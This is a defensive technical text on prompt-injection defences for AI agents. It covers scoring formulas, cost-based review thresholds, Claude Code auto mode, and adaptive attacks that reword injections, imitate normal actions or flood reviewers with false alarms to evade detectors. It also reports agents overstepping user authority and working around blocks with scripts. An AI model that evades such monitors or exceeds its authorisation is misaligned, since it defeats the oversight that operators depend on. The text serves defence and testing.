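A command that deletes a folder of passwords would rate highly on all three measures inside the maximum because they describe the same danger, and taking the maximum counts that danger only once. Multiplying by the injection evidence makes suspicious text raise the score of a dangerous action more than that of a mild one. The developers chose the weights, so the score is not a probability. ClawSentry uses it mainly to decide whether an action needs further review.

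### How SIEVE adds up its signals

SIEVE scores only the calls that its fixed checks can't settle. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a graph of expected calls. For each argument, the graph gives a value from the request, a named field in an earlier result, or a whole earlier result. The software allows a call if it matches exactly one expected step and every argument has the expected value. It can't check an argument whose value could come from anywhere in an earlier result, so it sends that call for scoring, along with any call that departs from the graph.

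On harmless AgentLure tasks, the system scored an average of 2.05 calls per task, compared with 3.60 when Liang and colleagues made it score every monitored call. The agent completed the same share of tasks either way. But the fixed checks confirm only where a value came from. If an attacker has changed the field that the graph specifies as the source of an account number, the system allows the payment without scoring it.

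For the remaining calls, SIEVE computes a weighted sum:

alignment = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source trust + 0.1 × (1 − tool risk)

Relevance measures how similar the user's request is to the agent's stated reason for the call. Necessity, called causal contribution in the paper, is a language model's rating of how far the task requires the call. Tool risk is a fixed number for each tool, such as 0.1 for reading a file and 1.0 for sending money. SIEVE approves a call that scores 0.8 or more, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between.

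With these weights, the judge's necessity score can outweigh the other three signals. The table assumes that the judge gives the highest necessity score (1) and that the source has the lowest trust score (0).

| Call | Tool risk | Alignment | Relevance needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money | 1.0 | 0.70 + 0.1 × relevance | 1.0 |
| Share a file | 0.7 | 0.73 + 0.1 × relevance | 0.7 |
| Send an email | 0.5 | 0.75 + 0.1 × relevance | 0.5 |

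SIEVE would approve even the payment if its relevance were also 1, because the sum would then be exactly 0.8. In practice, the agent's reason rarely matches the request that closely, so SIEVE would ask the user. SIEVE would approve the email at a much lower relevance. The relevance formula gives 0.5 to two texts with no measured similarity, so almost any reason related to the request is enough.

Distrust of the source can lower the sum by at most 0.1, and the thresholds for approving and blocking are 0.3 apart, so distrust can never turn an approved call into a blocked one. The judge of necessity can, because a necessity score of 0.28 or less blocks the call whatever the other signals are.

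An ablation, a test that removes one part of a system at a time, confirms how much SIEVE depends on the judge. With Kimi K2 as the agent's model, the strongest attack style on AgentDojo succeeded 29.5% of the time without a defence and 0.53% with SIEVE. Removing the necessity signal raised that rate to 4.95% and lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack from 82.5% to 66.5%.

Removing any of the other signals also increased the number of successful attacks, but that result is harder to interpret because the researchers redistributed the missing weight, which raised the weight on necessity to 0.78. A call with full necessity then needed only another 0.02 for approval, so the change loosened the rule as well as removing a signal. The researchers also gave sources a fixed trust value in all their tests, so the results don't show how well SIEVE would use real differences in trust.

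All 19 attacks that succeeded against SIEVE on AgentLure replaced instructions in an outside source that the user had asked the agent to follow. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had changed the event to tell the agent to share a budget file with an outsider, and the judge approved the action because it served the user's request.

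A separate rule could cover this gap by requiring a person to approve any outside share whose recipient appears only in untrusted text, whatever the sum. But the reviewer would need to know who was supposed to receive the file. Liang and colleagues point out that even the user may be unable to tell a genuine instruction from a false one once the original is gone.

### Reviewing in stages

Staged review runs a check that takes little computation on every call, and one that takes more only when the first leaves doubt. ClawSentry has three stages: fixed rules, a language model that answers once, and an agent that can read files but can't change anything. In 300 test runs, the rules handled 8,310 events, the language model reviewed 1,036 of them, and the agent received 114. The two later stages made 1,150 reviews in total, equal to 13.8% of the number of events.

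Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry against malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and code that a user installs for an agent. Across five agents, attacks succeeded 33.5% to 49.7% of the time without ClawSentry and 9.1% to 15.0% of the time with it. The agents still completed 98.7% of tasks with harmless skills. The rates without ClawSentry are those reported by the benchmark's publishers, as Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents without it. Installed packages are also easier to screen in advance than emails from strangers, and ClawSentry reviews each package before its first use. In a smaller test, turning off that review raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 23.7%.

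A system also needs to record what it has blocked, because an agent blocked from deleting a folder with one command may write a script to delete it. ClawSentry records the effect of each blocked action and checks later actions for the same effect, even if they use another tool. Without this record, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 19.3%, though the test had only 60 cases, so the difference is about four attacks.

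Some systems warn the agent instead of stopping it, which leaves the decision to a model that may already have read the malicious instructions. In another test of 60 cases, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time when ClawSentry blocked suspicious packages and 24.6% when it only attached a warning.

### Setting thresholds from costs

The same ranking of tool calls can lead to very different decisions. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds two scores, one for what a tool can do in general and one for the current request and its context. On 450 proposed tool calls involving indirect prompt injection, two settings with different weights and thresholds ranked the calls equally well.

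| Setting | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High thresholds | 15.7% | 0% | 88.9% |
| Low thresholds | 51.9% | 33.8% | 51.3% |

Neither setting looks attractive, because the score ranks calls poorly. On a measure of how well it puts the most dangerous calls first, it reached 0.449, while giving every call the same score would reach 0.364. Even with a much better score, an operator would need to know how much harm a missed attack and a wrongly blocked call would each do before choosing between two such settings.

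Let p be the probability that a call is harmful and L the loss if it goes ahead. Asking a person costs a, and that person catches a share h of the harmful calls. Blocking a harmless call costs B. If the reviewer approves every harmless call, the expected costs are as follows:

| Outcome | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | pL |
| Ask | a + p(1 − h)L |
| Block | (1 − p)B |

Asking is cheaper than allowing when a + p(1 − h)L is less than pL. Rearranging gives the first threshold:

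ask if p > a / (hL)

Blocking is cheaper than asking when (1 − p)B is less than a + p(1 − h)L, which gives the second:

block if p > (B − a) / (B + (1 − h)L)

Suppose a review costs the office €1 of staff time, the reviewer catches 80% of harmful calls, and wrongly blocking a call costs €20. The table applies the formulas to three calls.

| Call | Possible loss | Ask above | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
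| Large payment | €10,000 | 0.0125% | 0.94% |
| Supplier's invoice | €1,200 | 0.10% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary file read | €5 | 25% | 90% |

After the base-rate correction, a classifier score of 0.9 on balanced data means a 0.9% risk. At that risk, the engine should ask about both payments and allow the file read. For the large payment, the expected cost is €90 for allowing, €19 for asking and €19.82 for blocking. For the file read, it is about €0.05 for allowing, €1.01 for asking and €19.82 for blocking.

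The thresholds apply to the risk that this call is harmful, not to the chance that a text contains an injection. If one injected email in five leads to a harmful payment, a 0.9% chance of an injection becomes a 0.18% risk that the payment is harmful. The engine should still ask about both payments, but it is no longer close to blocking the large one.

The estimated loss also has to include later damage that the call makes possible. Reading the payroll does no damage until the data leaves the firm. €5 may be a fair estimate for the read if a reliable check covers every outgoing message, but otherwise it should include the cost of a leak.

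For large losses, the calculation gives the same result as a fixed rule. The threshold for asking about the €10,000 payment is a risk of one in 8,000. If an injection causes one payment in a thousand and the classifier catches 60% of them, an unflagged payment still has a 0.04% risk, about three times the threshold. The engine would therefore ask about every such payment, whatever the classifier's score. With these figures, the same applies to any payment above about €3,100, so a written limit is enough and is easier to audit.

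The reviewer's catch rate matters as much as the size of the loss, and 80% may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone spending the firm's money. The figures below apply these catch rates to the €10,000 payment.

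| Reviewer catches | Ask above | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0125% | 0.94% |
| 13.6% | 0.07% | 0.22% |
| 5% | Never | 0.20% |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, the engine should block the payment with a 0.9% risk instead of asking about it. In general, asking is worthwhile for some level of risk only if

a < hBL / (B + L)

Asking the reviewer about the file read is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 25% of harmful requests. Each question also adds to the approval fatigue that lowers the catch rate for payments.

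For the office assistant, a rule based on these figures could run in this order:

1. Block any call that the firm never permits, such as a change to the supplier list requested in an outside email.
2. Require approval for payments above €3,100, and for any payment to an account that appears only in untrusted text.
3. For every call, estimate the risk and compare it with the thresholds for that call's possible loss.
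4. Apply the strictest outcome from the first three steps.

### When a detector gives no answer

A detector can time out, crash or return an unreadable result. The policy engine must not treat a missing score as zero, or every text it checks during an outage will count as safe. In ClawSentry, if an optional review by the language model fails, the fixed rules' decision stands. If an action requires that review, the system holds the action until it receives a valid clearance. An office with the same rule could keep looking up calendar entries during an outage while payments waited.

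The cost thresholds give a similar result when a score is missing. A missing score normally carries no information, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the risk stays at the base rate. If that rate is 0.1%, the engine would ask about a €10,000 payment and allow an ordinary file read.

An attacker may be able to cause the failure, however, by sending a very long document or including text that makes a language-model judge refuse to answer, so a failure can be evidence of an attack. If the detector fails on 10% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless texts, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the risk from 0.1% to about 2%. The engine should then block the large payment, but it can still allow the file read. The operator can calculate the failure rate for harmless texts from the log but has to estimate the rate for attacks from tests.

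The time limit has to be long enough for the longest texts the assistant normally reads. With a one-second limit, a contract that the large Prompt Guard 2 scores in 20 pieces, one after another, would always count as a failure. Staff would soon find the resulting questions a nuisance.

The rule also has to cover what happens when nobody is there to answer. In unattended tests, ClawSentry treats every held action as blocked. This is safe for a payment that can wait until morning, but it can make an urgent task miss its deadline, so the penalty for a wrongful block (B) may need to be higher at night.

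### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses fixed rules, staged review and limits on repeated blocks in a widely used product. It originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that leaves most of these decisions to software. Each action goes through up to three checks:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search, along with any narrow permissions the user has set. The mode suspends broad permissions, such as one to run any Python code, because they would let dangerous commands skip the later checks.
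2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
3. A language-model classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Like AlignmentCheck, it doesn't receive tool outputs. The agent's explanations are also left out, because they might lead the classifier to approve a bad action. The classifier first outputs a one-word verdict, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If that verdict is to block, it evaluates the action again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second verdict replaces the first.

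| Test | First verdict | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager if it goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting branches on a shared server after a request to "clean up old branches". The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

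The session continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually causes only one retry. This justifies blocking at a lower risk than the office could accept for payments. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the process stops if nobody is available.

A separate detector scans tool outputs for injections and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds one. Anthropic argues that the two defences compound, because an attack has to get past the detector and then produce a call the classifier accepts. The benefit is smaller if the same attacks defeat both, as a politely worded injection that asks for something close to the user's request might.

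An outside stress test found much higher error rates. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 that did not (20%). A language model judged the actions, with human verification. Because the test varied features such as how many objects a command could affect, its cases were quite different from Anthropic's sample of everyday use.

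The miss rate was 70% among the 160 actions that belonged in the third check. These figures imply that about 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier because the fixed rules had already allowed them, so a better classifier would not have caught them. Operators who write fixed rules that allow calls have to test those rules as carefully as they test the classifier.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026. In the test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In another test, Trajectory Labs ran 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. This second result is weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against the models without it, and the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model.

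The same test gives better evidence that automated review can help a more vulnerable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex agent, followed 19.0% of the attacks when it had full access and 5.8% when it ran with Codex's automatic review.

By then, Anthropic had also given the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After these and related changes, its miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier may also now never approve sending code or secrets outside the user's environment, though this rule works only if it recognises that an action would do so. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

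## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Most tests of injection detectors use a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker can email the office assistant, see that no money has arrived, and change the next email. Security researchers call an attacker adaptive if they design their attack around a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

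### The attacker's two aims

An injection has to make the agent act, and it has to keep the detector's score below the threshold t. The share of attacks that do both is

P(success) = P(score < t) × P(agent acts | score < t)

An attacker who knows the detector has to evade it and still get the agent to obey, and these aims conflict. An open command may get the agent to act, but classifiers have seen many such commands in training. Text that reads like ordinary business mail scores low, but the agent is more likely to treat it as information than as an order.

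A test that covers only one of the aims can mislead. In their benchmark, Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if the detector lets it through, whether or not it would affect an agent. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of their attacks until the model obeyed, but without using the detectors' scores to guide the changes, so their results don't measure resistance to someone trying to avoid detection.

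Biswas had a language model write four new versions of each of 91 injections, and a program kept the version that the detector scored lowest. Biswas then gave the rewritten injections to a small Qwen model that was summarising documents. Of the original injections, 38.5% had worked on that model.

| | Prompt Guard 2, large | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before rewriting | 59.3% | 64.8% |
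| Missed after rewriting | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Worked after rewriting | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Missed and worked after rewriting | 15.4% | 16.5% |

Rewriting hid almost every attack from Prompt Guard 2, but more than half of the attacks that had worked stopped working. The attacker may have ended up worse off than without rewriting. In Biswas's larger test of 210 unaltered injections, with the same mix of attack types and the same Qwen model, 23% both got past Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and 29% did so against ProtectAI's detector. The rewriting program chose versions by their score alone, so it could replace a working attack that the detector already missed with a weaker one, whereas a human attacker would have kept the original.

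Biswas therefore treats the 15% to 17% as a lower bound, since a better rewriting program or more versions would raise it. That figure is an average, and the rate varied widely by type of injection. Injections meant to make the model put emoji in its reply had worked every time before rewriting, and afterward 9 of 13 still worked and got past ProtectAI's detector. Three types that had rarely worked before rewriting had no successes after it.

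### A disagreement about white-box attacks

In a white-box test, the attacker has the detector's parameters and can calculate how a change in the text would move the score. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on their own detector, which looks for injections in a model's internal state. A program adjusted each injection over 100 steps to lower the score and make the model give the attacker's chosen reply. PIShield still caught 98% to 100% of the attacks on four benchmarks, with 100 samples from each. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two aims may conflict, because changes that make the model produce that reply also make the injection easier to detect.

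Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found the opposite for Attention Tracker. With the same access and the same general method, their program raised the detector's miss rate from zero to 66% on one benchmark and from 69% to 100% on another. Every attack that escaped detection in that test also made the model give the attacker's answer. When the program could change more of the injection, the miss rate on the first benchmark rose to 96%. The samples were small (50 attacks on one benchmark and 25 on the other), but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

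Both results can be true, because they concern different detectors. Still, PIShield's result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Zou and colleagues report how many attacks the detector missed, but not how many worked on the model, so their program may never have found strong attacks. It also ran for fewer steps than the 500 that Nasr and colleagues cite for the best-known method of this kind, and they consider such methods unreliable for language models even at 500. They recommend programs that rewrite the text directly, but they did not include PIShield among the twelve defences they attacked.

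There is also direct evidence that an effective attack can escape PIShield. In *LongPIBench*, the detector missed up to 85% of the injections on a task, even though nobody had adapted the injections to evade it and nearly all of them work on an undefended model. Being effective and evading detection may well conflict in short texts under one kind of search, but they don't conflict in general.

### What the attacker can see

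Nasr and colleagues ran their search against four injection detectors and gave it each detector's score and verdict after every attempt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its attack program much less information. The program isn't told which defence is running or what the user will ask for. It plants one text that has to work for several different requests, and receives only the number of successes. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but did not stop the adapted ones.

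The table compares these results with two for MELON, the defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request. Each figure is the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector's score and verdict | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector's score and verdict | 71% |
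| PIGuard | Number of successes only | 28.0% |
| MELON | No knowledge of the defence | 76% |
| MELON | Its paper and implementation | 95% |

The two figures for PIGuard suggest that hiding the score helps, although the tests also differed in their tasks and search programs. But an operator can't hide the score of a detector that anyone can download. ProtectAI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are public, so an attacker can try thousands of versions of an injection on their own computer and send only the best one. Keeping the threshold secret adds little protection, because the attacker can aim for a score far below any threshold the operator is likely to use.

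Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants and found that people were better than software at getting past defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours people because only one of the many participants had to succeed, but a firm may also face many attackers. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop careless and opportunistic attacks.

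### Rewording, imitation and break-ins

The attacker needs a different method for each kind of signal, and some methods take far more effort than others. An attacker can defeat a text score by rewording the text, which a program can do with almost no effort.

An anomaly score ignores wording, so the attacker has to make the agent's actions look normal. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto described this kind of attack, which they called a mimicry attack, on detectors that, like Stephanie Forrest's, compare a program's system calls with a record of normal sequences. They showed that an attacker could disguise harmful calls by adding others that had no effect, until every short sequence matched the record.

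Someone attacking the office assistant has less control than Wagner and Soto's attacker had, because the agent chooses its own calls. The harmful action also has to look routine. An email reply containing confidential figures looks routine, but a payment to an account the firm has never used stands out if the baseline records account numbers. The attacker also has to know what is normal. Anyone can guess that an office assistant answers email, but only someone who has read the firm's correspondence knows which supplier sends an invoice on the first of the month.

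To get a better source-trust label, the attacker has to take over a source the firm trusts, and each attempt takes real effort. But a firm trusts many sources. If it had 200 suppliers, each with a 0.5% chance of a mailbox break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one break-in that year would be 63%. From inside a supplier's mailbox, the attacker can also read past invoices and copy their wording and timing, so one break-in can defeat all three signals.

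Attackers can also target rules written by a language model. Progent restricts an agent's tool calls with rules that a model writes and later updates. In the AutoDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but only Progent also resisted adapted attacks. Its developers also attacked the model that updates the rules, and report attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% with GPT-4o. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets up the same kind of attack with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B writing the rules, since a weaker model may be easier to mislead. ROPE avoids this problem because its router never reads tool outputs.

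The user's request also affects the result. Ma and colleagues sorted the AutoDojo tasks by how much the user had specified and found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said. A test made up of precise requests will therefore overstate how well the defence works in an office where people write vague ones.

### When a second detector helps

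Suppose two detectors each miss 40% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 16% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 40% do.

In Biswas's results, all three encoders and the language-model judge missed more than two thirds of the planted instructions that only changed the model's behaviour, so running them together would still miss many of these instructions. Biswas also tried to trick the judge by adding text addressed to it to about 210 malicious inputs. A comparison of miss rates showed that the effect differed greatly between the detectors.

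| Detector | Missed without the added text | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 70.8% | 80.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 55.7% | 4.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 68.1% | 18.6% |

The judge partly obeyed the text, while the encoders treated it as attack wording. An encoder running beside the judge would therefore catch most attempts to manipulate the judge in this way, but an attacker who knew about both detectors would leave the text out. The second detector is still useful because it removes one of the attacker's options. However, the 40% and 16% in the example no longer apply, because the attacker would look for a text that both detectors miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several detectors combined.

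An attacker will find it harder to defeat several signals together if they depend on different facts, since carefully rewriting a message can lower two text scores but can't change the sender or the receiving account. To guard against a break-in at a supplier, the firm needs a check that doesn't rely on the supplier's mailbox, such as a call to a known phone number before the first payment to a new account.

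### Deliberate false alarms

An attacker who can't get the assistant to make a payment may still be able to stop it from working. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) treats harmless prompts that look malicious as a second way for a jailbreak detector to fail, alongside evasion. An attacker can write such text on purpose, and this is much easier than evading a detector because the text only has to raise the score, without persuading the agent of anything.

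The harm depends on what the policy does after an alarm. A filter can hide a shared document that many tasks need. Limits on repeated blocks, like those in LivePI's gate and Claude Code's auto mode, carry a similar risk. If the agent keeps trying to follow the instructions in a hostile email, the repeated blocks can end the session and leave the remaining work undone.

False alarms can also wear down the reviewer. If an attacker sends the office 50 suspicious-looking emails in a day and the detector flags them all, the daily alarms rise from 21 to 71. At two minutes each, the extra alarms take 100 minutes to review. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often after many prompts, so a flood of harmless requests could make a reviewer more likely to approve a real attack. Staff might also raise the threshold, which would make every later attack less likely to be flagged.

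Several design choices limit the damage:

- The software groups alarms by verified sender, so that 50 emails from one stranger produce one request for review.
- A block applies to the flagged item and the calls that depend on it, and unrelated tasks continue in a fresh session.
- Nobody's address goes on a block list because of a message that failed sender verification. Otherwise an attacker could cut off a real supplier by forging its address.
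- Staff have a way to pay an urgent invoice by hand.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt adds up over many attempts, as false alarms do over the pieces of a long document. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, the chance is 9.5% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. The office receives two injections a day, or 730 a year, so at the same rate the chance of at least one success in a year is 52%. The 0.1% rate is close to the 0.09% that Trajectory Labs measured for three Claude models without auto mode.

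But attempts are rarely independent, as BrowseSafe-Adapt shows. Chen and colleagues built this adaptive attack from their collection of web injections. It starts with an unmodified injection from a real page and runs the agent in a sandbox. If the attack fails, one language model analyzes what the agent did and another revises the injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. They ran it on 1,024 tasks against each of seven models. The last column below shows what the formula would predict from the success rate of the first attempt.

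| Agent's model | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

The formula's estimate is far too low for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, because the attacker learns from each failure. It is far too high for Claude Sonnet 5, which suggests that on many tasks no version of the attack worked, so more attempts gained nothing. GPT-5.5 looks about four times as safe as Sonnet 5 on the first attempt but is about half as safe after 64. A test with one attempt per task can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order.

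These attacks were adapted to the agents, not to a detector, and the attacker saw more of the agent's behaviour than an outsider would. Many aimed only to change the agent's answer. When the goal was to change something in the sandbox, such as a file or a message, the success rate fell to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5. For the other five models, it was between 59% and 91%. A policy engine that checks tool calls should be judged mainly on attacks that aim to make such changes.

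Repetition also gives the defender more chances to catch an attack. If a detector has an independent 60% chance of flagging each attempt, the chance that ten attempts all go unnoticed is 0.4^10, or about 0.01%. The firm benefits only if somebody recognizes that the alarms are related and acts on them, which is another reason to group them by sender. It doesn't benefit from attempts the attacker makes on a private copy of the detector.

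### A test protocol

The test should run on a copy of the office's system with invented accounts, files and contacts, so that a successful attack does no harm. It can proceed in this order:

1. Write down what the attacker knows. One group of testers should learn only whether each attack worked. A second group should have the detector's scores, the thresholds and the written policy. If the detector is public, the second group's result is the one to plan around.
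2. Fix the detector, its threshold, the rules and the agent's model before the attack begins. Measure false alarms with exactly these settings on harmless outputs from the office. Jia and colleagues found that PromptGuard missed none of the standard attacks on two benchmarks, but it also flagged 89% and 84% of the clean texts. If anyone changes the threshold after seeing the attacks, both measurements have to start again.
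3. Choose tasks from the requests that staff really make, including the vague ones. Give the attackers several goals, such as a payment, a file share and a misleading reply. Add disruption as a separate goal, and measure it by how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes.
4. Set a budget of attempts, computing time and working hours. A firm might allow 64 automated attempts per task, plus two days for a person who has read the policy. Report the success rate after 1, 10 and 64 attempts. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a day on ordinary rented hardware is enough to break it.
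5. Run the same tasks without the defence, with the defence against standard attacks, and with the defence against adapted attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* uses these three conditions and repeats the runs, since an agent may act differently each time. It is also worth running the adapted attacks without the defence. If they fail there too, the attack was weak and the test has not shown that the defence works.
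6. Count a success only when the money, file or message has gone where the attacker wanted. Check this in the system's records, and check doubtful cases by hand, because an attack that fools the agent can also fool a language model that is grading the result.

Recording where each attack stopped makes the result more useful. In an invented test of 300 tasks, each with one final attack, the counts might look like this:

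| Stage | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|
| Sent | 300 |
| Missed by the classifier | 240 |
| Agent requested the harmful call | 90 |
| Policy engine allowed the call | 12 |
| Reviewer or later check failed to stop it | 9 |

The classifier caught 20% of these attacks, but only 3% succeeded. Most of the protection came from the agent ignoring the injection and from the policy engine's other rules, so changing the model or loosening one of those rules would do the most damage. If none of the 300 had succeeded, the operator could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, assuming the tasks were independent. That limit would hold only for attackers with the same knowledge, budget and skill as the testers.
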